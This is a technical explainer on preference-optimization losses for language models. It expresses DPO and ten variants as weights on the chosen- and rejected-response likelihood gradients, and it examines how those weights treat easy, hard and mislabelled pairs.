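# How Preference Losses Weight Chosen and Rejected Responses, and Whether the Differences Between Them Matter

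## Preference pairs, likelihoods and the family of losses

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They use gradient descent to minimize a single loss function, which depends on the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Zephyr-β and Nemotron-4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

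Researchers have since proposed dozens of other losses, each with its own argument for why it should work better. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that many of them push the model along the same two directions and differ only in how hard they push along each. If so, choosing a loss means making a few design decisions, and experiments can test how much each one matters.

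### Likelihoods and supervised fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y_1 | x) + log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

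Here π is the model, often called the policy, and T is the number of tokens. No term in the sum can be above zero, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69. Some losses therefore divide the sum by the response's length, written |y|, to get an average per token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to example responses by minimising −log π(y | x) over a set of them. It usually comes before preference training, and turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. But the SFT loss has no term for bad responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a model of 350 million parameters on good responses alone and found that the log-probability of worse responses to the same prompts rose too, sometimes above that of the good ones.

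A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l stand for "winning" and "losing"). Human labellers, or another model acting as judge, choose between the two responses.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

Before DPO, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages after SFT. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a number R(x, y) for each response. They use the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which a labeller prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to maximise the average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy usually taken after SFT. The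 KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses produced by π, the model being trained. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from that same objective. For one prompt, with y drawn from π, it is to maximise

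E[R(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − R(x, y)/β]. The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(R(x, y)/β). The product π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because over all possible responses it sums to some number Z(x) other than 1. Dividing by Z(x) fixes that, and defines

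π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π_opt, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_opt is the optimum. The best model under the penalty is therefore the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

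This formula was known before DPO and is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human preference that contains only the optimal model and the reference model. Putting the trainable model π in the place of π_opt and maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

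L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

This is the ordinary logistic loss of a two-way classifier. Rafailov and colleagues call β log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward because the language model now also serves as the reward model. They also proved that the cancellation loses no generality, because two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal model.

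The guarantee concerns the optimum, though, and says little about the route that training takes on a finite set of pairs.

### Response scores, margin and β

Most later losses have the same form as this one but change its parts. The response score r is the number a loss computes from a response's probability. In DPO it is the log-ratio log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, r_w − r_l. The constant β multiplies the scores inside the loss.

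If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and a rejected response of the same length −100, the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, because the model equals the reference and both log-ratios are zero. Later in training, the model's log-probabilities are −118 and −108. The log-ratios are then +2 and −8, the margin is 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss has fallen to −log σ(1), or about 0.31. The rejected response is still far more probable than the chosen one. The loss would be the same if both of the model's log-probabilities were lower by 50, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

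β carries over from the KL penalty, where a larger value holds the model closer to the reference. Inside the loss the effect comes about through the scale of the margin. To bring the modelled probability of the preference to 0.73, β times the margin must equal 1, which takes a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 but only 2 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

### The variants and their motives

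An early objection to DPO concerned preferences that are nearly certain. If labellers always prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that only with an infinite difference in reward, and the DPO optimum gives the other response zero probability whatever the value of β. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this is common in small samples. Labellers may favour a response 80% of the time, but if the dataset contains only one comparison, one response will appear to win every time. Their loss, IPO, pulls the margin towards a finite target of 1/(2β). Suppose there are two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and labellers always prefer the same one. DPO then drives the preferred response's probability to 1 for any β, while IPO stops at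 σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected to the reference model because it takes memory and computation and isn't used when the finished model generates text. As in the example above, a pair can have a positive margin while the rejected response is still more likely. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average as its score and subtracts a constant γ from the scaled margin, so that the margin has to exceed γ.

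ORPO also drops the reference model, and it merges preference training with SFT. Its score is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the response's length-normalized probability (the exponential of its mean log-probability per token). In *ASFT*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept the log-odds but replaced the comparison between responses with separate terms for the two absolute likelihoods. They argued for this change on the grounds that losses built on the Bradley–Terry model lower the rejected response's likelihood faster than they raise the chosen one's.

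The table lists eleven losses in one notation. In each row, r is the score in the second column. L_SFT is the SFT loss on the chosen response, and λ, λ_w and λ_l are fixed weights. KTO subtracts a baseline κ, which is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over the data. Each formula gives the loss for a single pair, and training minimises the average over all pairs.

| Loss | Score r | Formula | Motive |
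|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | log-ratio | −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)) | Reach the RLHF optimum without reinforcement learning |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | log-ratio | (r_w − r_l − 1/(2β))² | Keep the margin finite when preferences look certain |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | mean log-probability per token | −log σ(β(r_w − r_l) − γ) | Score responses by the likelihood that guides generation |
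| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | log-probability | −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)) + λ L_SFT | Drop the reference model, with an SFT term alongside |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | log-odds | L_SFT − λ log σ(r_w − r_l) | Penalise rejected responses during SFT, in one stage |
| ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) | log-odds | L_SFT − λ[log σ(r_w) + log σ(−r_l)] | Train on absolute likelihoods |
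| NCA (noise contrastive alignment) | log-ratio | −log σ(βr_w) − ½ log σ(−βr_w) − ½ log σ(−βr_l) | Tell the optimal model's responses from noise |
| Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) | log-ratio | −log σ(r_w − r_l) + (r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))² | Tie each score to a target, so that both cannot sink together |
| APO-Zero (anchored preference optimization) | log-ratio | −σ(βr_w) + σ(βr_l) | Move each response up or down relative to the reference |
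| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | log-ratio | −λ_w σ(βr_w − κ) − λ_l σ(κ − βr_l) | Model human utility; needs no pairs |
| DIL-BCE (direct imitation learning, binary cross-entropy form) | log-ratio | −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l) | Treat alignment as imitation of the chosen responses |

A few entries in the table need care when compared with the original papers. The published version of IPO multiplies the square by β, which doesn't change the optimum. Wang and colleagues write β for the weight called λ here, and their log-odds use the plain probability of the response. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the length-averaged version and of the table's formulas for NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. For DIL-BCE, the table gives the formula whose derivatives match those that Chen and colleagues list.

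Published versions of the KTO loss use different signs. Meng and colleagues put a plus before the second term, but minimising that expression would raise the likelihood of the rejected response. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives KTO as a weight times one minus a utility, modelled on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of how people value gains and losses. In that form, the utility has a minus sign for both chosen and rejected responses.

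*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) motivates NCA with a hypothetical batch in which one response comes from the optimal model and the rest are noise from the starting model. It derives the probability that a given response is the one from the optimal model. For a batch of two, that probability has the same logistic form as Bradley–Terry.

Losses with different motivations can have nearly the same formula. DPO, SimPO, CPO and ORPO are the same expression with a different score in each, once the SFT terms and SimPO's γ are removed. Similarly, ASFT without its SFT term is DIL-BCE with log-odds in place of log-ratios, although the ASFT paper started from a problem with gradients and the DIL paper from imitation learning.

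### Benchmarks and competing claims

Most comparisons of these losses use the same few datasets and benchmarks. UltraFeedback is a public preference dataset whose prompts cover instruction following, coding, creative writing and mathematics. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge a model's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Its length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard is similar, but it has 500 harder, mostly technical queries and uses an earlier GPT-4's answers as the baseline.

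Papers that introduce a loss tend to report that it outperforms others on these tests. In one of Meng and colleagues' setups, which used Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.4% after SFT alone, 9.8% with CPO, 11.8% with IPO, 15.1% with DPO and 21.5% with SimPO. Hong and colleagues reported that ORPO improved on DPO, and Wang and colleagues reported that ASFT improved on both. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned all the losses under one protocol and found that many of these advantages disappear. Lambert judges the choice of algorithm "far less important than the initial model and the data used". These results raise the question of whether the losses train different models or the same one.

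## Writing every loss as two weights on the same two gradients

All eleven losses in the table depend on the trained model only through the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Everything else in the formulas (the reference model's probabilities, the response lengths, β, γ, λ and KTO's baseline κ) acts as a constant during a training step. The losses can therefore all be written in one form and compared term by term.

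### The chain rule

Write z_w for log π(y_w | x) and z_l for log π(y_l | x). The gradient of such a quantity is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, and a small move along the gradient raises the quantity as fast as possible. The likelihood gradients are

s_w = ∇z_w and s_l = ∇z_l

For any differentiable loss L(z_w, z_l), the chain rule gives

∇L = (∂L/∂z_w) s_w + (∂L/∂z_l) s_l

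Gradient descent moves against ∇L. Define the chosen weight as d_w = −∂L/∂z_w and the rejected weight as d_l = ∂L/∂z_l. The step then follows

−∇L = d_w s_w − d_l s_l

The formula of the loss enters only through d_w and d_l, which are single numbers even if the model has billions of parameters. With these signs, a positive d_w pushes the chosen response's likelihood up and a positive d_l pushes the rejected response's likelihood down. Whether each likelihood moves that way also depends on how far s_w and s_l overlap. The weight ratio is d_w/d_l.

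Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, introduced this form for a broad template of losses:

L = −[m(h_w(z_w) − h_l(z_l)) + Λ(z_w)]

Here h_w and h_l turn log-probabilities into scores, m is an outer function such as log σ, and Λ is an optional extra term on the chosen response. Differentiating gives d_w = m′h_w′ + Λ′ and d_l = m′h_l′, where a prime marks a derivative at the current values. Without the extra term, m′ cancels from the ratio d_w/d_l, leaving h_w′/h_l′. So replacing the logistic function in DPO with a square or a hinge changes the size of the two weights but not their ratio. Changing the ratio requires different scores or an extra term.

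Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to losses with a separate term for each response, and called the result the incentive-score decomposition. The incentives are the two weights, and the scores are the likelihood gradients. This use of "score" comes from statistics and is unrelated to the response score r.

Most of the experiments use Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size before updating the parameters, so multiplying both weights by the same constant makes little difference to the update. The update does depend on the ratio between the weights, their signs, and how they vary from pair to pair and over time.

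### The weights of eleven losses

Finding the weights of a particular loss takes two derivatives. The outer one is usually that of −log σ(u), which is −σ(−u). The inner one is the derivative of the response score r with respect to the log-probability z, and it depends on the type of score:

- For a log-ratio or a plain log-probability, it is 1.
- For a mean log-probability per token, it is 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.
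- For the log-odds of the length-normalized probability p, it is 1/(n(1 − p)). The log-odds are log p − log(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to log p is 1 + p/(1 − p), or 1/(1 − p), and log p is z/n.

In DPO, for instance, the loss is −log σ(βM), where M is the margin r_w − r_l. The derivative of the loss with respect to M is −βσ(−βM). Raising z_w raises M by the same amount, and raising z_l lowers M by the same amount, so both weights equal βσ(−βM).

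The table below gives the weights for all eleven losses. n_w and n_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and σ′(u) is σ(u)σ(−u), the slope of the logistic function. For losses that use a reference model, the last column gives the weights when the model equals the reference model.

| Loss | Chosen weight d_w | Rejected weight d_l | d_w and d_l at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
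| DPO | βσ(−βM) | βσ(−βM) | β/2, β/2 |
| IPO | 1/β − 2M | 1/β − 2M | 1/β, 1/β |
| SimPO | (β/n_w) σ(γ − βM) | (β/n_l) σ(γ − βM) | no reference |
| CPO | βσ(−βM) + λ | βσ(−βM) | no reference |
| ORPO | 1 + λσ(−M)/(n_w(1 − p_w)) | λσ(−M)/(n_l(1 − p_l)) | no reference |
| ASFT | 1 + λ/n_w | λp_l/(n_l(1 − p_l)) | no reference |
| NCA | βσ(−βr_w) − ½βσ(βr_w) | ½βσ(βr_l) | β/4, β/4 |
| Cal-DPO | σ(−M) + 1/β − 2r_w | σ(−M) + 1/β + 2r_l | ½ + 1/β, ½ + 1/β |
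| APO-Zero | βσ′(βr_w) | βσ′(βr_l) | β/4, β/4 |
| KTO | λ_w βσ′(βr_w − κ) | λ_l βσ′(βr_l − κ) | λ_w β/4, λ_l β/4 |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−r_w) | σ(r_l) | ½, ½ |

The 1 in the ORPO and ASFT rows comes from their SFT terms. Gorbatovski and colleagues average that term over tokens too, which turns the 1 into 1/n_w.

Some relations are easier to see in this form than in the original formulas. KTO with κ = 0 and λ_w = λ_l = 1 has exactly the same weights as APO-Zero, so the two are the same training procedure at that setting, even though KTO was motivated by prospect theory. In ASFT, σ(−r_w) equals 1 − p_w and cancels the same factor in the denominator, so the loss term for the chosen response's odds has a constant weight, as in SFT.

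NCA's chosen weight changes sign when βr_w equals log 2, which at β = 0.1 means a log-ratio of about 6.9. Above that, the weight is negative and the loss lowers the chosen response's likelihood. IPO's sign change depends on the margin instead, and both weights become negative once M exceeds 1/(2β).

The papers behind these rows contain a few misprints. In an appendix, Gorbatovski and colleagues put a plus sign before the rejected response's term in the gradient of the ASFT loss. It should be a minus, because gradient descent with the printed sign would raise the likelihood of the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues omit a minus sign from their entry for IPO and another from an intermediate line of their general derivation, but their final formulas for the changes in likelihood are correct.

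### One pair under six losses

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, a pair has log-ratios of −4 for the chosen response and −14 for the rejected one. Both responses are now less likely than under the reference model, and the margin is 10. The table includes a pointwise logistic loss, −log σ(βr_w) − log σ(−βr_l), which is DIL-BCE with its scores multiplied by β. A pointwise loss is the sum of a separate term for each response, whereas a pairwise loss such as DPO depends only on the difference between the scores.

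| Loss | d_w | d_l | Direct push on the two likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 | chosen up, rejected down, equally hard |
| APO-Zero | 0.024 | 0.016 | chosen up, rejected down, ratio 1.5 |
| Pointwise logistic | 0.060 | 0.020 | chosen up, rejected down, ratio 3 |
| NCA | 0.040 | 0.010 | chosen up, rejected down, ratio 4 |
| IPO | −10 | −10 | chosen down, rejected up |
| Cal-DPO | 18 | −18 | both up |

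For DPO, the scaled margin βM is 1, so both weights are 0.1 × σ(−1) = 0.027. For the pointwise logistic loss, the chosen weight is 0.1 × σ(0.4) = 0.060 and the rejected weight is 0.1 × σ(−1.4) = 0.020. The chosen response has become less likely, so it gets a large weight, while the rejected response has already become much less likely, so it gets a small one.

IPO's target margin at this β is 5. The actual margin is 10, so each weight is 2 × (5 − 10) = −10 and the step shrinks the margin. DPO's weight ratio is also 1, but its step widens the margin. Describing a loss therefore requires the signs of the weights as well as their ratio.

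Cal-DPO has a separate target for each score, +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. Both scores are 9 below their targets, so the loss pushes up the likelihood of both responses, including the rejected one.

If the log-ratios change to +2 and −8, the margin is still 10, so the weights of DPO and IPO do not change. The weights of the pointwise logistic loss become 0.045 and 0.031, which are much closer to equal than before. The scale of the scores matters at least as much. At log-ratios of −4 and −14, the original form of DIL-BCE, which has no β, has weights of 0.98 and less than one millionth.

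### Equal weights at the first step

Training normally begins with the model equal to the reference, so every log-ratio is zero. At that point, DPO, IPO, NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and DIL-BCE all have d_w = d_l, as the last column of the table of weights shows, so their first step on each pair follows the direction of s_w − s_l.

For DPO and IPO this is automatic, because a pairwise loss on log-ratios has equal weights throughout training. It holds for the other four because their designers made the term for the chosen response as steep at zero as the term for the rejected one. The same is true of several related losses that Chen and colleagues analysed. DDRO (direct density ratio optimization) has d_w = 1 and d_l = exp(r_l)/(2 − exp(r_l)). DIL-LSIF, which is related to DIL-BCE, has d_w = exp(r_w) and d_l = exp(2r_l). In both losses, the two weights are 1 at the reference.

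For each loss, the starting weights in the same column depend only on β, so they are the same for every pair in the dataset. The gradient over the first batch therefore points in the same direction under all six losses and differs only in size. Adam's first update depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient component, so with the same learning rate, the six losses would produce nearly the same model after one step.

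The result covers only the first of about 478 steps in the setup of Gorbatovski and colleagues, a single pass through UltraFeedback's 61,135 training pairs in batches of 128. It also holds only for losses with a log-ratio score, no length normalization and no added SFT term. SimPO normalizes by length, so its ratio is n_l/n_w from the start, or 1.5 for a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 300. CPO adds an SFT term and has no reference model to set its scores to zero. With β = 0.1, λ = 1 and starting log-probabilities of −120 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one, its weights are 1.09 and 0.09, a ratio of about 12. For KTO, the result holds only if λ_w = λ_l.

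### Does DPO favour lowering the rejected response?

A well-known criticism of DPO seems to contradict the equal weights in the table. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, argued that the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. They wrote the loss in terms of two probability ratios, x_1 = π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) and x_2 = π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x):

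L_DPO = −log( x_1^β / (x_1^β + x_2^β) )

The derivative with respect to x_1 is −βx_2^β / (x_1(x_1^β + x_2^β)), and the derivative with respect to x_2 is βx_2^(β−1) / (x_1^β + x_2^β). The ratio of the first's magnitude to the second's is x_2/x_1. Training makes x_1 larger than x_2, so the ratio falls below 1 and moves towards zero. Feng and colleagues concluded that DPO mostly teaches the model what a bad response is and much less about what a good one is.

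The algebra is correct, but in the worked example both weights are 0.027, even though the derivative for the rejected response is about 22,000 times as large as the one for the chosen response. There x_1 is exp(−4), or 0.018, and x_2 is exp(−14), or 0.0000008, so the derivatives have sizes of about 1.5 and 32,000.

The two results differ because they use different coordinates. The derivative with respect to log x_1 is x_1 times the derivative with respect to x_1, and likewise for x_2. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.018 gives 0.027, and so does multiplying 32,000 by 0.0000008, up to rounding. In log-probabilities the two derivatives are exactly equal in size, so the ratio x_2/x_1 comes entirely from the change of variable.

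Training adjusts the model's parameters; if it adjusted x_1 and x_2 directly, the choice of coordinates would be a matter of taste. The gradient of x_1 with respect to the parameters is x_1 s_w. The small factor x_1 cancels the 1/x_1 in the derivative of the loss, so the step is βσ(−βM)(s_w − s_l) in either coordinate system. If a step raises z_w by 0.01 and lowers z_l by 0.01, each probability changes by about 1% of itself. This changes x_1 by 0.00018 and x_2 by 0.000000008, so the chosen response's ratio changes about 22,000 times as much as the rejected response's, even though the loss has a much smaller derivative with respect to it.

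The same paper also claims that the uneven shape of this gradient field explains why DPO depends on good SFT beforehand, since a poor SFT model starts in a bad region. But Feng and colleagues drew the field with both reference probabilities set to 1, which amounts to having no reference model. In ordinary DPO, the SFT model is the reference, so every pair starts at x_1 = x_2 = 1 regardless of that model's quality. The paper reports no experiments on either claim.

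The criticism correctly observes that rejected likelihoods often fall further than chosen ones rise. DPO's weights are equal, so the cause must lie in the gradients s_w and s_l. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected response's gradient is often longer than the chosen one's.

The argument from x_2/x_1 has nevertheless shaped later methods. *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to increase this ratio. It splits the DPO loss into two terms and, in each, replaces one response's log-ratio with a "pilot" value computed from a random subset of that response's tokens. Treating the pilot values as constants, the paper derives a new ratio of x_2/x_1 times a factor f. Under the same assumption, when the gradients are taken with respect to log-probabilities, x_2/x_1 disappears and f is exactly the weight ratio d_w/d_l. So the method does change the balance between the two responses, and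 f exceeds 1 when the rejected response's likelihood is falling quickly. *SGDPO* reports scores up to 9.19% higher than DPO's in relative terms. That gain may be real, but it would come from giving the chosen response more weight than DPO does, not from correcting an imbalance in DPO.

### The argument for near-equivalence

It is tempting to take the shared directions as the reason why many differences between losses disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned them. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

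1. On each preference pair, every loss pushes along the same two directions, s_w and s_l.
2. The model and the data determine those directions, and the loss does not.
3. Tuning brings the weights of different losses close together.
4. Losses with close weights train models with close results.

The choice of loss would then hardly matter once each loss has good settings. The claims about tuning and about close results are empirical, but the mathematics already settles much about the other two.

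By the chain rule, any loss that is a function of z_w and z_l has the same two gradient directions, so losses that share them need not produce similar models. For example, the loss z_w − z_l trains the model to produce the response that labellers rejected, but it uses the same s_w and s_l as DPO, with weights −1 and −1. SFT on the chosen response has weights 1 and 0, and SFT on the rejected response has weights 0 and −1.

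The possible steps on one pair form a plane in a space of billions of dimensions, and a loss can pick any direction in that plane. A loss has much more freedom over a whole dataset, because the gradient over UltraFeedback's 61,135 training pairs is a sum of 122,270 likelihood gradients and the loss sets a separate coefficient for each. No loss of this kind can act directly on a third response to the same prompt, whose probability changes only as a side effect of moving along s_w and s_l. Good and bad losses share this restriction, so by itself it is not evidence that the good ones are similar to one another.

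The claim that the model and data determine the directions holds only at a single moment in training. Given the current parameters and a pair, s_w and s_l are the same for every loss, and Chen and colleagues call these shared directions "local" in their abstract. But after the first few steps, the current parameters depend on the loss. Two losses with different weights produce different models with different likelihood gradients, so their next steps would differ even if their weights then happened to agree.

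For example, Yuan and colleagues derive the likelihood gradient of a one-token response for a model in which only the last layer learns. The component belonging to that token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If one loss has raised p from 0.1 to 0.9 and another has left it at 0.1, the component is one ninth as large under the first loss as under the second.

Measurements on full models also show that the loss influences the gradients' directions. During training, Chen and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between s_w and s_l, which is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With the same model and data, the similarity followed different curves for different losses, and for CPO, for example, it reached small values.

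Two losses that start with the same weights on the same two gradients can still produce very different models. DDRO and DIL-LSIF both have weights of 1 and 1 at the reference, so their first steps are the same. When Chen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with each, the DIL-LSIF model averaged 36.2 over six benchmarks, while the DDRO model averaged 16.5 and scored zero on both mathematics tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same two losses finished at 45.1 and 45.3. These runs used one learning rate for all losses on a given model, so DDRO may have failed on Mistral only because the rate didn't suit it. DDRO's rejected weight also grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches twice its reference value, which could make training unstable.

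The argument therefore depends on empirical evidence. If tuned losses give similar results, either their weights must stay close through most of training or the results must be insensitive to the weights over a wide range. The decomposition lets us test both possibilities, since d_w and d_l are easy to compute at every step, but it gives no reason to expect either.

### Losses outside the form

The two-gradient form needs a loss that depends on exactly two sequence log-probabilities, but some methods use more than two responses. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Preference Optimization* that developers often generate several candidate responses per prompt, and that standard DPO keeps only the best and the worst. Their loss compares a set of chosen responses with a set of rejected ones. Each response has a strength exp(βr), where r is its log-ratio, and the loss is the negative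 logarithm of the chosen set's share of the total strength.

The chain rule still applies, but with one likelihood gradient per response. Let P be the rejected set's share of the total strength. Each chosen response then has a weight of βP times its share of the chosen set's strength, and each rejected response has a weight of β times its share of the total strength. The weights in each set add up to βP, so the chosen and rejected totals are equal, just as DPO's two weights are. With one response in each set, P becomes σ(−βM) and the loss is DPO. With more responses, two numbers are not enough to describe the weighting, because the loss also determines how each total is divided within its set.

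Other methods weight some tokens more than others, which changes the directions. In Chen and colleagues' table, the token-weighted method TI-DPO has the same d_w and d_l as DPO, but its s_w and s_l are weighted sums of individual token gradients. Two losses with the same d_w and d_l can therefore update the same model differently.

Methods that collect fresh samples during training break the assumption of fixed data. If the current model writes the responses that labellers or a reward model compare, models trained with different losses soon have different training pairs as well as different parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues excluded such methods to isolate the effect of the loss, and Chen and colleagues left them to future work.

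*DeepSeekMath* (2024) does cover them in a related scheme, which describes each training method by its data source, its reward function and a "gradient coefficient" that multiplies the likelihood gradient, much as d_w and d_l do. The coefficient is always 1 for SFT. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it varies with the reward model's reward for each response. DPO uses responses sampled from the SFT model before training starts, while GRPO samples them from the model as it trains, so the two methods differ in their data as well as their coefficients.

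## How a loss divides its effort between easy and hard pairs

The gradient over a batch is a sum over its pairs, so the weights also determine which pairs the model learns most from. In a pairwise loss on log-ratios, the common weight depends only on the margin M. A large positive margin marks an easy pair, one that the model already separates in the labelled direction. A negative margin means the model separates the pair in the opposite direction, either because the pair is hard or because the label is wrong.

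### Weight as a function of the margin

DPO's common weight, βσ(−βM), falls smoothly from β at very negative margins towards zero at very positive ones. IPO's weight, 1/β − 2M, falls linearly and turns negative past its target margin. SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) uses a hinge loss, max(0, δ − M), whose weight is 1 until the margin reaches δ and zero after that.

The table gives the weights at β = 0.1. SLiC-HF's original hinge compares log-probabilities, but the table's version compares log-ratios, with δ = 5 to match IPO's target. The margin M alone does not determine the weights of the two pointwise losses, so the table uses a chosen score of M/2 and a rejected score of −M/2, which makes the chosen and rejected weights equal.

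| Loss | M = −10 | M = 0 | M = 10 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| IPO | 30 | 10 | −10 | −90 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointwise logistic | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.0076 |
| APO-Zero | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.0070 |

Adam largely cancels a loss's overall scale, so the useful comparison is how the weight changes along each row. Between margins of 0 and 50, DPO's weight shrinks by a factor of 75 and the pointwise logistic weight by less than 7. At negative margins, DPO's weight can never exceed twice its value at 0, while IPO's has already tripled at −10. The even split makes the pointwise losses look better than they should. If a margin of 50 comes from scores of −10 and −60, the pointwise logistic loss still pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.073.

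How far training moves along these curves depends heavily on the model. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, computed DPO's weight on held-out pairs, with β = 0.1. Over the first 4,500 training examples from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average weight fell by 43.5% for Pythia-410M but by only 3.7% for LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B's average margin rose by less than 1, and at such margins DPO weights all pairs nearly equally. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the weight fell by 16.2% for Qwen1.5-7B.

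### Removing the weight

Rafailov and colleagues argued that DPO needs its falling weight because a version without it can make the model degenerate. Their evidence comes from a baseline in an appendix, called "unlikelihood". It directly raises log π(y_w | x) and lowers log π(y_l | x), with an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second term, so its weights are 1 and α on every pair throughout training.

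On prompts from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, the model's summaries soon turned into the word "when" repeated dozens of times at a sampling temperature of 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless. They kept it for an easier task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where they tried four values of α from 0.05 to 1.

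With α = 1 the loss is z_l − z_w, which has no minimum. Training can always lower it by making the rejected response less likely, and the weight on each pair stays constant however large the margin gets. DPO's loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but the weight it gives the pair shrinks towards zero.

The ablation consists of two printed samples, with no measurements. Removing the weight also removes the reference model, which enters DPO's gradient only there. So the ablation is good evidence that pushing down rejected responses with a constant weight is dangerous, but it is weak evidence for the sigmoid in particular, because a hinge loss or IPO's linear weight would also stop the push.

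### Mislabelled pairs

A weight that falls as the margin grows is a drawback when labels are wrong. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, pointed out that as a model learns from correct pairs, it tends to disagree with pairs whose labels are reversed. The margins of those pairs become negative, and DPO's weight is largest for negative margins.

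Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped. At the start, the flipped pairs hold 10% of the total weight. If they later sit at a margin of −10 and the correct pairs at +10, with β = 0.1, their share of the weight is 23%. If the correct pairs reach +50, it is 92%. Most of the increase occurs because the correct pairs lose weight as the model learns them.

The other losses weight a flipped pair differently. At a margin of −50, IPO's weight is 110, eleven times its starting value, and it grows without limit as the margin falls. The hinge's weight stays at 1. APO-Zero's weight drops to 0.007, so a pair that the model strongly contradicts has little effect on training.

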